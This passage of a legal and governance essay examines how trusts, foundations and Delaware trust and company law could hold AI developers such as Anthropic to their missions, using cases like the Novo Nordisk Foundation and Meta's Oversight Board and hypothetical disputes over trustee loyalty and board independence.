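The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls Novo Nordisk, the listed company that makes the drugs Ozempic and Wegovy, with about a quarter of the capital but about three quarters of the votes. The foundation's articles give it four aims: to provide a stable basis for the companies' commercial and research work, and to support medical research, diabetes hospitals in Denmark, and scientific, humanitarian and social purposes. Fried and Reiter argue that the foundation can achieve the first aim just by keeping control, but needs steady dividends for the other three. They conclude that the foundation, like the Hershey Trust, mostly wants what other stockholders want.

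The foundation used its power in 2025. Novo Nordisk's share price had dropped by more than half since mid-2024 as its American rival Eli Lilly gained ground in weight-loss drugs. The foundation wanted a quick and extensive change of the company's board, while the board preferred a more gradual one. In October the chair, Helge Lund, and six other independent directors announced they would leave. In November stockholders elected the foundation's candidates, including Lars Rebien Sørensen as chair. Sørensen, a former chief executive of the company, already chaired the foundation, so the two boards now share a chair, a much smaller overlap than at OpenAI.

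The foundation therefore won within weeks, and the public knew about the dispute because a listed company must announce such changes. The episode shows that a foundation with clear voting control can replace a board quickly, which Anthropic's trustees could not do alone. But the foundation used that control to improve commercial results, which other investors also wanted, even if some disliked the method. The episode is weak evidence about whether a foundation would replace a board that was making too much money at the public's expense.

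Denmark has many foundations that own companies, including the one that controls the brewer Carlsberg, and the Danish Business Authority supervises them. The Authority can order a foundation's board to correct a breach of the law or of the foundation's charter, dismiss board members in serious cases, and lower board pay that it considers excessive. A foundation needs official permission to change its purpose, and its founder and the founder's close relatives may not form a majority of its board without consent. Foundations must also publish annual accounts that show what their board members earn.

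Several of these rules address ways that the trusts governing AI developers could be captured. A supervisor with power over pay could have acted earlier at Hershey. A rule on founders' majorities addresses influence that an American attorney general might notice only after a dispute. The authority's staff can also recognize unusual pay or an unusual contract by comparing the many foundations they see, but no American state has dozens of AI developers' foundations to compare.

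The Danish authority mainly checks whether boards obey the law and their charters, and leaves business judgments to them. A board that approved a hurried release after a proper meeting would probably satisfy it. The authority would therefore be much better at catching self-dealing than deference to managers, and self-dealing is probably the smaller danger at Anthropic, where trustees own no stock.

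### What research on foundation-owned companies finds

Economists have studied Danish foundations because there are enough of them to compare. Earlier research had found, to many economists' surprise, that companies owned by such foundations were on average about as profitable as companies with ordinary investors. Henry Hansmann and Steen Thomsen examined 113 foundations and the companies those foundations owned from 2003 to 2008. They found that the companies did better where there was more "managerial distance", for example when the foundation's board members did not also run the company. A foundation's directors can then judge the company's managers much as an outside owner would.

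Other work by Thomsen and colleagues suggests that foundation-owned companies last longer. In a comparison that supporters of foundation ownership often quote, about 60% of them survive for 40 years, against about 10% of other companies. The gap is probably not all due to the foundations, since founders usually set one up only after their company has succeeded, and a company that has already lasted for decades is more likely to survive than a new one. The study of managerial distance has a related weakness. Boards may find it easier to keep their distance from a company that is doing well, so good results could be a cause of distance as well as an effect of it.

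The bigger limitation for AI developers is that these studies measure profit and survival. Those are much of what a foundation with a diabetes program needs from its company, but no comparable figures exist for how well a foundation restrained its company when restraint was costly. The Danish results do answer the common objection that a company without ordinary owners will waste money and decay. They also give a reason to worry about OpenAI's overlapping boards, because separation between foundation and company seems to help even where profit is the goal. It should matter at least as much where the foundation may need to oppose the company.

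### Meta's Oversight Board: judges paid by the company they judge

In 2019, Meta, then called Facebook, set up the Oversight Board to review its decisions about what users may post. The board can tell Meta to restore or remove a particular post, and it also advises Meta on its policies. Meta created a Delaware purpose trust to separate the board from the company. *Independence With a Purpose*, by Thomas, Duda and Maurer, explains that the trust owns a small company, which employs the board's staff and contracts with its members. Trustees decide whether to end a member's contract, so Meta cannot dismiss a member whose ruling it dislikes.

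The trust behind Meta's Oversight Board has the same legal form as Anthropic's Trust, whose trustees choose and renew one another. But under the Oversight Board's *Deed of Amendment* (2023), which includes the full trust agreement, Meta appoints the trustees and designates their chair. Meta can also direct a trustee to resign, without giving a reason, during a window after the trustee's first two years and again at the end of each later three-year term. It can also remove a trustee accused of certain kinds of misconduct in a formal criminal complaint, even if no prosecutor ever acts on the complaint.

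Meta also has a say over conflicts of interest. Each trustee must tell Meta every year that they have no undisclosed conflicts, and a trustee with a disqualifying tie needs the consent of both Meta and the other trustees to stay. These checks could catch a trustee who took money from a rival platform. They are much less useful against a trustee who is too close to Meta, because Meta would have no reason to object.

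The funding rules offer partial protection. Meta gave up its claim to the money it put in, and the trust must keep that money in a US government money market fund unless Meta agrees to something else. But apart from two narrow exceptions, nobody has to add money. Meta provided $130 million at the start and another $150 million in 2022. If the trust had enough money left for 18 months and the board were considering a ruling that would embarrass Meta, the trustees would know that Meta would decide whether to make a third payment. Anthropic's Trust also gets its money from the company it oversees.

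The board's first serious test was whether it could get accurate information from Facebook. The company had a program called cross-check, which gave posts by celebrities and politicians extra review before removing them. When the board asked about the program, Facebook said it affected only a small number of decisions. In September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* published internal documents, taken by former employee Frances Haugen, showing that it covered millions of accounts. The board, which learned the program's size only through this leak, then said that the company had not been fully forthcoming. Trustees at an AI developer who asked how often engineers skipped a safety test could get a similarly incomplete answer.

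In January 2025, Meta ended its fact-checking program in the United States and relaxed its rules on hateful speech. That April, the Oversight Board criticized Meta for announcing the changes hastily and outside its usual procedure, but Meta kept them. Meta's commitment to follow the board covers rulings on individual posts, and even there the trust agreement says only that Meta "intend[s] to follow" them. The board has overruled Meta on many posts, but it could only advise on the policy changes, which affect millions of others.

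Meta gave its Oversight Board a small, well-defined power and has mostly respected it. A ruling on one post costs the company almost nothing, so this is weak evidence that an AI developer would accept a six-month delay to its main product. The board's experience is more relevant to problems with access to information and funding, which arise whenever a company holds the records and funds its overseer.

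The trust also has an advantage that the other three cases lack. Meta and the trustees can amend the agreement only with each other's consent, so neither side could impose a retroactive term limit like the one at Ben & Jerry's. Because the agreement is public, outsiders can also see how it has changed. In the 2019 version that Thomas and colleagues describe, individual trustees generally served five-year terms. By 2023 the first term was two years and later terms were three, which gave Meta more frequent chances to replace a trustee. The shorter terms may have a harmless explanation, but anyone who compares the two versions can at least ask Meta for it.

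## Trust law: tests of loyalty and who can bring a claim

A trustee who trades her vote for a gift breaches her duty of loyalty, but a court will not act until someone with the right to sue brings a claim. Delaware law governs Anthropic's Trust. Before considering remedies, a Delaware judge would ask whether the plaintiff may sue, whether the trustee was disloyal or used her power for an improper purpose, and whether the trust agreement excuses her.

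A hypothetical case illustrates all of these steps. An AI developer has a trust like Anthropic's, whose five trustees elect some of the developer's directors. One trustee, Maya Lind, runs a charity that builds rural clinics. In March, a venture capital firm that invested early in the developer gives the charity $20 million. In May, the trustees must fill a board seat. One candidate is an aviation accident investigator who wants longer testing before each release, and the other is a retired banker whom the firm has recommended. The other four trustees split evenly. Lind, who has not told them about the grant, votes for the banker.

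### Who may sue

Courts long refused to recognize most trusts without beneficiaries. In 1804 the English judge William Grant struck down a bequest to the Bishop of Durham for purposes of "benevolence and liberality". Those purposes were too broad to be charitable, and any other trust needed a person who could enforce it against the bishop. ITPA's *The Beneficiary Principle under English law* quotes Grant's rule: "There must be somebody in whose favour the court can decree performance." Charities are exempt because the attorney general enforces them.

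Section 3556 of title 12 of the Delaware Code allows a trust for a declared purpose even if the purpose is not charitable and the trust has no beneficiary. An enforcer can sue in place of a beneficiary. The trust agreement can name the enforcer. If it names nobody, or the last person named is no longer willing and able to serve, the Court of Chancery, which hears Delaware's company and trust disputes, appoints one. The agreement may also give the enforcer or someone else "exclusive standing", which means that nobody else can sue to enforce the trust.

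Under the Delaware General Assembly's *Chapter 89*, the person who sets up a trust, called the settlor, may also sue to enforce it and may choose others to do so. Anthropic states in its registration statement that it created the Trust, so it is probably the settlor.

The 2023 trust agreement, as Morley and colleagues described it, let the company and long-standing groups of stockholders enforce the Trust. The agreement was still private on October 7, 2026, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Anthropic changed the Trust's arrangements before its listing, so who can enforce the Trust may have changed too. loops also found nothing in the charter then in force that let stockholders override the Trust, and inferred that the rule must be in the trust agreement. If so, the trust agreement determines both who can sue the trustees and who can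 overrule them.

Under the 2023 terms, the people most likely to capture the Trust are also the people entitled to sue over it. A company sues when its directors or managers decide to. Anthropic's trustees elect and can remove at least three of its seven directors, so a suit against captured trustees would need the support of directors they elected, or of the founders' side, which may approve of what the trustees are doing.

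Stockholders are not much better placed to sue. Counsel described the stockholders' threshold for suing as a percentage of the company's equity, not of its votes, so Google and Amazon might qualify. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, and that Amazon caps its stake at 12%. An investor that ties its funding to revenue targets would gain from a hurried release, so it is unlikely to sue over one. Members of the public who bought shares in November 2026 will not have held them for long.

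Lind's case could easily end here. The venture capital firm that made the grant may be one of the few parties with the right to sue over it. The chief executive likes the banker, so the company does nothing. A pension fund that bought stock at the listing objects, but it has not held the stock long enough to sue. Another early investor could sue, perhaps one that distrusts the venture capital firm, but it would be spending its own money to slow down a company it partly owns.

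### Whether a court can appoint an enforcer

Section 3556 gives outsiders only one option, which is to ask the Court of Chancery to appoint or remove an enforcer. The petitioner must have an interest in the trust's purpose "other than a general public interest." Read literally, the section does not require a vacancy, so a petitioner might ask the court to replace a company that is serving as enforcer but refuses to act.

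But everybody has an interest in the long-term benefit of humanity, and the statute excludes that kind of interest. It would probably also exclude a state attorney general, who speaks for the general public. Courts have drawn a similar line for charities. In *Hooker v. Edes Home* (1990), the highest court of the District of Columbia let elderly widows challenge trustees' plans for a home meant for poor widows, because the widows were a small and identifiable group with more at stake than other people.

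Anthropic's Trust has no group as clear as those widows. The best candidate might be someone harmed by one of the company's models. The Trust's purpose refers to the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and she could argue that she is one of them. The company would reply that its models affect hundreds of millions of people, a group almost as broad as the general public. A former trustee or a safety engineer at the company could make a similar argument, with similar weaknesses. It is hard to say how a judge would rule.

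The trust agreement can also remove the right to petition, which applies only where the agreement does not provide otherwise. Delaware has made it easier to exclude outsiders. The older version of its law, Delaware Code's *Trust for other noncharitable purposes* (2020), already allowed for an appointed enforcer. The bill that rewrote it added the option of exclusive standing, according to a synopsis on Plural Policy. A settlor may reasonably want that option, since a trust with a famous purpose could otherwise be sued by campaigners who disagreed with it.

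The rewritten law added one safeguard by making an enforcer a fiduciary unless the agreement provides otherwise. A company acting as enforcer would then have to consider the Trust's purpose when deciding whether to sue. But Chapter 33 of the Delaware Code also recognizes enforcers who are not fiduciaries, and a company's lawyers would have strong reason to make it one of them.

Enforcers and trustees may also be able to settle a claim in private. Delaware lets the people interested in a trust resolve disputes about it by written agreement, without a judge. For a purpose trust with enforcers, each enforcer counts as an interested person, and no beneficiary has to consent. A company that was the only enforcer could therefore release a trustee from a claim without anyone outside seeing the agreement.

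Co-trustees may be better plaintiffs than any outsider. Section 3327 of title 12 of the Delaware Code lets the Court of Chancery remove a trustee on its own initiative or at the request of the settlor or a co-trustee, among others. The administrative trustee of Anthropic's Trust might have less to fear from a dispute with the company than the other trustees, but it is a hired service provider and seems unlikely to start one.

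Company law may offer another way to bring a claim. Section 225 of Delaware's corporation statute lets any stockholder, however small their holding, ask the Court of Chancery to decide whether a director's election was valid. The pension fund could argue that Lind's vote was invalid and that the banker therefore does not hold the seat. The developer would object that the fund was trying to enforce the trust agreement, which it has no right to do, and a judge might well agree.

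In Lind's case, the two trustees who voted for the investigator learn of the grant in September, when a clinic opens with the firm's name over the door. They ask the court to remove Lind and cancel the vote. If the trust agreement gives only the developer standing to sue, its lawyers will immediately ask the judge to dismiss the case, and they have a good chance of succeeding. Otherwise, the case goes on.

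### The duty of loyalty

Under the sole-interest rule, a trustee must use her powers only for the beneficiaries and may not let her own interests or anyone else's influence her. It is no defense that the beneficiaries also did well.

Under the no-further-inquiry rule, a plaintiff does not have to prove what the trustee was thinking. If a trustee buys a house from the trust, a beneficiary can have the sale undone without showing that the price was low or the trustee dishonest. The classic case is *Keech v Sandford* (1726), in which a trustee held a lease on the profits of Romford Market for a child. When the landlord refused to renew the lease for the child, the trustee renewed it for himself. The court still made him hand it over to the child.

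In *Stegemeier v. Magness* (1999), the Delaware Supreme Court held that a lower court had been wrong to apply corporate law's more forgiving loyalty standards to trustees who had sold property to a company they owned.

Some scholars, including the Yale law professor John Langbein, think the rule is too harsh. Langbein argued in a 2005 article that a trustee should be able to defend a conflicted deal by proving it was in the beneficiaries' best interest. He noted that the rule dates from a time when courts were bad at finding facts, so a dishonest trustee could easily hide them. His argument is reasonable for a house, which has a market price, but a vote has no such price, so a trustee who could defend her vote on the merits would nearly always succeed. A purpose trust therefore needs the strict rule more than a family trust does.

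Courts apply the duty of loyalty to charities by treating the charitable purpose as the beneficiary, and they would presumably do the same for a noncharitable purpose trust. But some parts of the rule assume that an actual beneficiary exists. For example, a beneficiary who knows all the facts can normally consent to a conflict. In a purpose trust, consent would have to come from the court, the trust agreement or perhaps the enforcer. If the venture capital firm belonged to a group with the right to enforce the trust, Lind might argue that the group had approved the firm's own grant.

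Anthropic's Trust adds another difficulty because its purpose includes the company's pursuit of profit. A trustee who always sides with investors can say that she is serving that part of the purpose, but she could not say the same of a gift to her own charity. Lind might reply that clinics benefit humanity too, but a judge would probably reject that argument because the trust exists to influence how a company develops AI.

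Even so, the no-further-inquiry rule might not help the plaintiffs. Lind neither bought anything from the trust nor sold it anything. The $20 million never belonged to the trust, and after the vote the trust still held the same share. The Uniform Trust Code, a model law adopted by most states but not Delaware, has a separate rule for voting stock that requires the trustee to act in the beneficiaries' best interests. A judge who took a similar view would have to consider whether the banker was a sensible choice, and two trustees with no known conflict thought so.

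The plaintiffs have a better argument under another old rule, which forbids a trustee to accept payment from an outsider for something she does as trustee. Lind received nothing herself, but the charity pays her salary, and much would depend on the details. A gift of $20 million two months before a vote would look much more like payment for her vote if the charity usually raises $25 million a year than if it raises $2 billion. Her failure to disclose the grant also counts against her. A trustee who discloses a grant and leaves the room before the vote has done nearly everything the law requires.

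The loyalty claim therefore survives, though the plaintiffs will probably have to prove a connection between the money and the vote. If Lind had supported the banker only because she had been friends with the firm's partners for 20 years, the claim would be much weaker. A judge could still find her disloyal, but would have almost no basis for doing so.

### A valid vote for the wrong purpose

Even if the judge decides that the gift was not a payment for Lind's vote, the plaintiffs can argue that she used her power for a purpose it was not meant to serve. Lawyers call this fraud on a power, although the trustee need not have acted dishonestly. In *Vatcher v Paull* (1915), Lord Parker explained that the doctrine covers any use of a power for a purpose "beyond the scope of or not justified by the instrument" that created it. He thought the most common example was a bargain that benefited someone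 the power was not meant to help.

This test suits votes for directors because a vote can fail it even when the formalities were followed. Lind attended a properly called meeting, the banker was eligible, and the minutes are in order, but a court could still cancel the vote if she supported him in order to repay the firm.

*Grand View v Wong* (2022), a case from Bermuda, concerned a trust that held part of a family's wealth for the descendants of two brothers who had founded a large Taiwanese business. The trustee had an express power to add and remove beneficiaries. It removed the whole family, added a purpose trust as the new beneficiary, and transferred all the assets, about $560 million, to the purpose trust. The wording of the power covered every step, but the Privy Council in London, Bermuda's highest court of appeal, held the transfer void because the power existed to benefit the people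 for whom the trust had been set up.

The trustee in that case argued that the founders had wanted their wealth to go this way, but the court looked for the purpose in the trust documents. A court could apply the same reasoning to trustees of an AI developer who defer to its founders. The founders may have designed the trust and understand its mission better than anyone, but their later wishes do not change what the agreement requires.

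Delaware's courts apply a similar idea to companies. In *Schnell v. Chris-Craft Industries* (1971), directors moved a stockholders' meeting to an earlier date to hinder their challengers, and the state's Supreme Court stopped them even though the bylaws permitted the change. No Delaware decision seems to have applied the doctrine to a purpose trust's vote for a director. Extending it that far would be a modest step, but Lind's lawyers would still argue against it.

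The case is harder if Lind had mixed motives, wanting to please the firm but also believing that the board needed someone who understood finance. In *Eclairs v JKX Oil & Gas* (2015), a case about a company's directors, Lord Sumption of the UK Supreme Court suggested asking whether the directors would have made the same decision without the improper purpose. Three of the five judges left that question open. Under Sumption's test, a message from February in which Lind called the investigator the best candidate she had seen would be strong evidence against her. Ten years of speeches about the need for bankers on technology boards would probably be enough to show that she would have made the same choice anyway.

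The vote count also matters, because the banker would not have won without Lind's vote. If the vote had been four to one, a judge might remove Lind but leave the banker in place, since three other trustees would have chosen him for their own reasons.

The doctrine is much less effective against trustees who do nothing. If they never vote to remove a director, there is no vote for a court to cancel. A court can intervene when trustees fail to consider using a power, but trustees can avoid this by discussing the directors once a year and recording in the minutes a decision to make no change. Loyal trustees would leave the same minutes, so this test would usually fail to detect capture by inaction.

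### What the trust agreement can excuse

Most of these duties are default rules, and Delaware gives the writers of a trust agreement unusual freedom to change them. Under section 3303 of title 12, as it appears in the Delaware General Assembly's *HB 412* (2014), an agreement may restrict or eliminate the general law that applies to trustees, including their duties, standard of care, liability and the grounds for removing them.

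Under Delaware law, a trust agreement cannot protect a trustee from liability for her own wilful misconduct, or stop a court from removing her for it. But Delaware defines wilful misconduct narrowly, as intentional wrongdoing, where wrongdoing means "malicious conduct or conduct designed to defraud or seek an unconscionable advantage". Negligence, gross negligence and recklessness do not count.

Two Delaware cases suggest how serious a trustee's failings must be to make the trustee liable. In *Duemler v. Wilmington Trust* (2004), a trust company that had failed to pass on information about an investment escaped liability because the lapse was not wilful misconduct. In *Mennen v. Wilmington Trust* (2015), a family trustee had kept putting the trust's money into struggling companies in which he had a personal stake. A judicial officer found that he had acted in bad faith and recommended damages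 of tens of millions of dollars.

The effect on Lind depends on the kind of clause in her agreement. One kind limits liability, for example by making trustees pay damages only for wilful misconduct. Lind would then owe no damages for carelessly failing to mention the grant, but she would still have breached her duty. The court could still remove her if the agreement kept the ordinary grounds for removal.

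Another kind of clause changes the duty itself. An agreement might allow trustees to vote on any matter even if a stockholder supports an organization they work for. This could be reasonable, because people who run charities make plausible trustees and rich technology investors give to many charities. But under such a clause, Lind's vote might not be a breach. The plaintiffs would have to prove wilful misconduct, and a gift that went entirely to clinics would be hard to describe as an unconscionable advantage. An email to the firm promising to "look after" its candidate in return for the grant might be enough to prove misconduct, but silence alone probably would not be.

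A trust agreement can also limit access to information. In *McNeil v. McNeil* (2002), Delaware's Supreme Court held that trustees had breached their duty by not telling one of the heirs that he could already receive money, despite a term in the agreement meant to bar any court from reviewing their decisions. Section 3303 now allows an agreement to limit a beneficiary's right to information for a time. A purpose trust has no beneficiaries, so an enforcer's access to the trustees' records may depend almost entirely on the agreement. Under a narrow agreement, a group of stockholders could have the right to sue Lind but no way to learn about the grant.

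It is not publicly known whether Anthropic's trust agreement contains any of these clauses, unless the company has published the agreement since October 7. Morley and colleagues describe the trustees' powers and the enforcers in some detail but do not mention waivers of duty. That omission does not show whether the agreement contains any, but Delaware lawyers commonly include some limit on liability, since few people would serve as trustees without one.

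### What a court can do

If the claim gets this far, the court can use section 3581 of title 12 to remove or suspend a trustee, appoint someone to act in her place, order her to account for what she has done, cut her fee, cancel an act, or make her repay money.

Removal is the most useful remedy in Lind's case because it ends the problem without requiring the judge to put a monetary value on anything. The remaining trustees could achieve the same result more cheaply by declining to renew her one-year term, but they are split two against two, and the pair who supported the banker may see no reason to lose an ally. If a judge removed Lind, the four would have to choose her successor and might not agree on one.

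Canceling the vote would be messier. By the time the court rules, the banker may have sat on the board for a year and helped to approve two model releases. Courts generally protect outsiders who relied on a director's apparent authority, so those decisions would stand. Canceling the vote would also leave the seat empty, which could help the side that Lind had favored. loops reports that under Anthropic's charter before the listing, the chief executive broke tied board votes. At a developer with a similar rule, the chief executive would decide any ties caused by the empty seat until the trustees filled it.

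Repayment would be the least useful remedy. Damages are meant to restore what the trust lost, and a trust whose only asset is a share with no economic rights has lost no money. Courts can also take away a disloyal trustee's profit, but the $20 million paid for clinics, and the judge would be reluctant to take that money away from patients. Lind might have to give up part of her fee, and perhaps any bonus the charity paid her for bringing in the grant. Under section 3556, any money recovered for the trust could be spent only on the trust's own purpose.

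Time limits could also decide the case. Under the Delaware Code, a departing trustee can limit the time to sue to 120 days by sending a report that tells the recipient she is leaving, discloses the facts behind a possible claim and states the deadline. If Lind resigned in June and sent such a report to the company, the company would lose its right to sue in October. An enforcer appointed later by a court might argue that its own 120 days had never started because it had received no report. Trustees serve one-year terms, so they have frequent chances to leave in this way.

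### The same case at a charity

Suppose instead that Lind sits on the board of a charity like the OpenAI Foundation, takes the same grant, and votes for the same banker. Standing would hardly be an issue, because the attorney general can sue without owning stock or getting permission from anyone involved. An agreement giving someone else exclusive standing would not prevent the state from suing. The state also would not need public evidence such as a named clinic, since it can subpoena the firm's emails.

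Anthropic probably could not have had this kind of supervision by calling its trust charitable. A charitable trust must generally have only charitable purposes, and the trust's purpose includes the company's pursuit of profit. Delaware Code's *Administration of charitable trusts or noncharitable purpose trusts; cy pres rule* (2026) also covers both charitable and noncharitable purpose trusts when a trust's purpose fails and a court must decide what to do with it. That rule would not apply because of capture, since a captured trust's purpose can still be achieved.

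But the attorney general would have a harder time proving disloyalty at a charity like the Foundation, because it is a corporation. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), Delaware's attorney general challenged a stock swap between a charitable foundation and members of its founding family, some of whom were its directors. The state's Supreme Court held that corporate law applied rather than the stricter law of trusts, because the founder had chosen to make the foundation a corporation. The directors could therefore defend the swap by showing it was fair, and they won.

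So Lind would face a stricter test as a trustee but might never be sued. As a director of the charity, she would face a plaintiff who could issue subpoenas, but she could argue in her defense that the banker was a good choice.

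## Company law: tests of independence and control

Trust law governs how Anthropic's trustees vote, but the directors they elect serve a Delaware corporation and are subject to company law. Any shareholder has some right to question the board's actions.

The Trust can fill the board's seventh seat only with the nominating committee's consent. loops found that one of the Trust's four board seats was still empty on October 7, after the software executive Jay Kreps resigned in May 2026. Suppose the trustees nominate a former nuclear safety regulator who wants longer testing before each release. In this example, the committee consists of Daniela Amodei, who sits on the real committee, and two invented outside directors, Hale and Ferrer. Amodei and Hale vote to refuse the regulator, and Ferrer votes to accept. The committee explains that the board needs someone who has run large data centers.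 The seat stays empty, leaving three directors on each side.

### What directors owe the trustees who chose them

If the regulator had taken the seat, she would have owed the trustees no special loyalty. A Delaware director owes her duties to the corporation and all its stockholders, whoever elected her. In *Phillips v. Insituform* (1987), the Court of Chancery rejected the idea that directors elected by a special class of stock owe that class a special duty.

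A director could still listen to the trustees. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, under the registration statement, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy but can give advice. A director whom a trustee asks to vote for a four-month delay may do so if she reads the test results and concludes that a delay is best for the company, but not only because the trustee asked. She also could not bind herself in advance to follow the trustees' instructions. In *Abercrombie v. Davies* (1956), the Court of Chancery refused to enforce an agreement that required directors to vote the way the agents of a group of stockholders decided.

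The trustees' wishes and the director's duty will often coincide, because a public benefit corporation's directors must consider its mission anyway. Fried and Reiter note that at Anthropic, OpenAI and Ben & Jerry's, any duties mission guardians owe to investors do not stop them from putting the mission above profit. But if the trustees want something that has little to do with the company's purpose, such as a contract for a trustee's charity, the director should refuse, even though the trustees may be able to replace her.

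A trustee who also became a director would owe loyalty to both the Trust and the company, and could not excuse disloyalty to one by pointing to her duty to the other. *In re Trados* (2013) concerned the $60 million sale of a software company, from which the holders of ordinary stock received nothing. Several directors were also partners in the venture capital funds that held preferred stock, and the judge found that they had a conflict. They still won, because the ordinary stock had been worthless before the sale. None of Anthropic's directors is publicly known to be a trustee as well, but nine of the OpenAI Foundation's 11 directors have this kind of double duty.

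### When a director counts as independent

Courts normally leave a board's decisions alone under the business judgment rule, which presumes that directors were informed, acted in good faith and believed they were helping the company. A stockholder can overcome the presumption by showing that most of the directors who made the decision had a personal interest in it or were not independent of someone who did.

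Daniela Amodei arguably has an interest in the refusal, because the regulator might have cast the deciding vote on whether she and her brother kept their jobs. Hale has no such interest, so a judge would ask whether he could decide freely when a colleague had so much at stake.

The first test is whether a financial benefit matters enough to a particular director to affect his judgment. Anthropic's outside directors receive $425,000 a year in cash and stock. Courts would generally regard this as normal pay, and it means little to a billionaire like Reed Hastings. But if Hale ran a small security company that earned a third of its revenue from Anthropic, a judge could readily doubt his independence, because Anthropic, whose president is Daniela Amodei, would be his largest customer.

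Personal ties are harder to assess. In *Beam v. Stewart* (2004), a stockholder sued over the conduct of Martha Stewart, who held about 94% of the votes in her media company. The complaint said that some directors moved in her social circle and that one had known her for years. Delaware's Supreme Court held that ordinary friendship was not enough to cast doubt on a director's independence. The stockholder needed facts suggesting that a director would rather risk their reputation than their relationship with her.

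In *In re Oracle* (2003), two Stanford professors on Oracle's board investigated claims of insider trading against other directors. Those directors included a fellow Stanford professor, a major donor to the university, and Oracle's chief executive, Larry Ellison, who had been discussing large gifts to Stanford. Neither investigator stood to gain personally, but the judge, Leo Strine, found that they had not proved their independence, because people care about their institutions and colleagues as well as their own gain.

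The burden of proof also differed between the two cases. The professors had to show that they were independent, while the stockholder in *Beam* had to show that the directors were not. Someone challenging Hale would, like the stockholder, have to show a lack of independence. A 20-year friendship with a founder might not be enough, but the case would be much stronger if a founder had promised $50 million to Hale's university as well.

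Delaware made such challenges harder in March 2025 by amending section 144 of its corporation statute, which covers transactions with conflicts of interest. If a listed company's board has determined that a director meets the stock exchange's independence criteria, courts must presume he is disinterested in a transaction to which he is not a party. A plaintiff can rebut the presumption only with "substantial and particularized facts" about a material interest or relationship. The presumption could protect Hale, but not Daniela Amodei, who is an executive.

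Under the amendments, a director's nomination or election by an interested person is not, by itself, evidence that the director lacks independence. This protects the Trust's directors from the charge that they must be the trustees' agents. It also means that someone who suspects the founders of choosing their friends needs evidence beyond the choice itself.

### Who is a controlling stockholder

The law imposes extra duties on a controlling stockholder because of their power over the company. Until 2025, judges decided case by case who qualified. In a 2024 ruling on Elon Musk's pay, the Court of Chancery found that he had controlled Tesla with about 22% of the votes. Section 144 now lists three grounds for control, any one of which is enough. The table applies them to the Trust and Founder LLC.

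| Ground for control | The Trust | Founder LLC |
|---|---|---|
| Holds most of the votes in general elections of directors, or in elections for a majority of the board | Probably: it casts every vote for the four Class T seats | Probably: it casts 50.1% of the votes for the other three seats |
| Has a right to put people of its own choosing in a majority of the seats | Probably not: it has a free choice for only three of seven | No: it can fill only three |
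| Holds at least a third of the votes, plus managerial authority that makes its power equal to majority control | No: trustees have no managerial authority | Probably: its members include the chief executive and the president |

The Trust's case depends on the consent rule. Its lawyers could argue that a stockholder who needs a committee's permission for its fourth director does not control a majority of the board. UA.News reports that Anthropic calls itself a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules because of the Trust's power, but a Delaware judge need not follow a stock exchange's test.

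Founder LLC's lawyers could reply that its 50.1% counts only in elections for a minority of the seats. The founders also run the company, which weakens that argument. But their control depends on agreement among themselves. According to Popular AI, if a majority of the continuing founders cannot agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes generally follow those of Class A holders. A court could therefore find that Founder LLC controlled Anthropic in one dispute but not in another.

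The definition does not rule out two controllers. If the Trust is one, investors could sue the trustees for using its power badly. In a 2024 decision about the retailer Sears Hometown, the Court of Chancery reviewed the removal of two directors by Eddie Lampert, a controlling stockholder who wanted to stop them from liquidating much of the business. The judge held that a controller who votes to change a company's course may not harm the company knowingly or through gross negligence. Lampert met that standard because he sincerely believed the liquidation would destroy value, though he lost on a later transaction.

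Trustees who removed directors over a hurried release could probably meet that standard too, since Anthropic's stated purpose would support them. But controllers have much more freedom when they choose not to vote for change. Controller status therefore exposes trustees to lawsuits mostly when they act, and trustees who kept compliant directors in place for ten years would have little to justify in court.

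### When a controller has a conflict

If a controlling stockholder takes a benefit that other stockholders do not share, Delaware courts may apply a standard called entire fairness. The defendants must then prove that both the process and the result were fair to the company. Litigating under this standard is expensive and the outcome is uncertain, so companies try to avoid it.

In a 2024 case about the dating company Match Group, Delaware's Supreme Court held that a controller could avoid this review only with the approval of both a committee of independent directors and the other stockholders. Klehr Harrison's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Validity of Amendments to Section 144* (2026) presents the 2025 amendments as a response to that decision and others that had unsettled companies.

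Either approval is now enough to give most transactions a safe harbor. A committee must know the material facts, have the power to reject the transaction, and approve it in good faith and without gross negligence, by a majority of its disinterested members. Alternatively, the transaction can be conditioned on approval by a majority of the votes cast by informed, disinterested stockholders. A controller who buys out the public stockholders still needs both approvals for a safe harbor. Anyone without one can still try to prove that the transaction was fair. A safe harbor protects a transaction from both damages and orders such as injunctions, according to Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor Amendments* (2026).

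A stockholder of the energy company Clearway challenged the amendments in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy*. According to Richards, Layton & Finger's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Section 144's Statutory Safe Harbor Procedures* (2026), the Court of Chancery asked the state's Supreme Court whether the legislature had unconstitutionally taken away part of the Court of Chancery's power to grant fair remedies, and whether it had unconstitutionally wiped out existing claims. On February 27, 2026, the Supreme Court unanimously answered no to both questions. According to WilmerHale's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Amendments to Delaware General Corporation Law* (2026), the ruling confirms that the legislature may set the standards by which courts review controllers' transactions.

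In the regulator's case, a stockholder would first have to show that the founders gained something from the refusal. The empty seat leaves the Trust's side without a fourth vote. If Anthropic kept its earlier rule on tied votes, which loops describes, the chief executive can break a tie unless he has a conflict of interest. Section 144 covers a "financial or other benefit", which could include keeping this advantage.

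The founders would answer that nobody knows how the regulator would have voted. *Maffei v. Palkon* (2025) helps them. Stockholders in that case objected to the travel company TripAdvisor's move to Nevada, where its directors and controller would face less risk from lawsuits. Delaware's Supreme Court held that this benefit was too speculative because it depended on future disputes that might never arise. A judge could easily take the same view of the regulator's future votes, and the business judgment rule would then probably protect the refusal.

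If the judge did find a benefit, the committee's two-to-one vote would not qualify for the safe harbor. If Hale is disinterested, he and Ferrer split evenly, so there is no majority of the disinterested members. If he is not, Ferrer is the only disinterested member and voted for the regulator. The refusal might have been protected if Ferrer had also voted for it and the committee had been told the material facts. Founders who want legal protection therefore have a reason to win over the outside directors, since a single dissent like Ferrer's can deny them the safe harbor.

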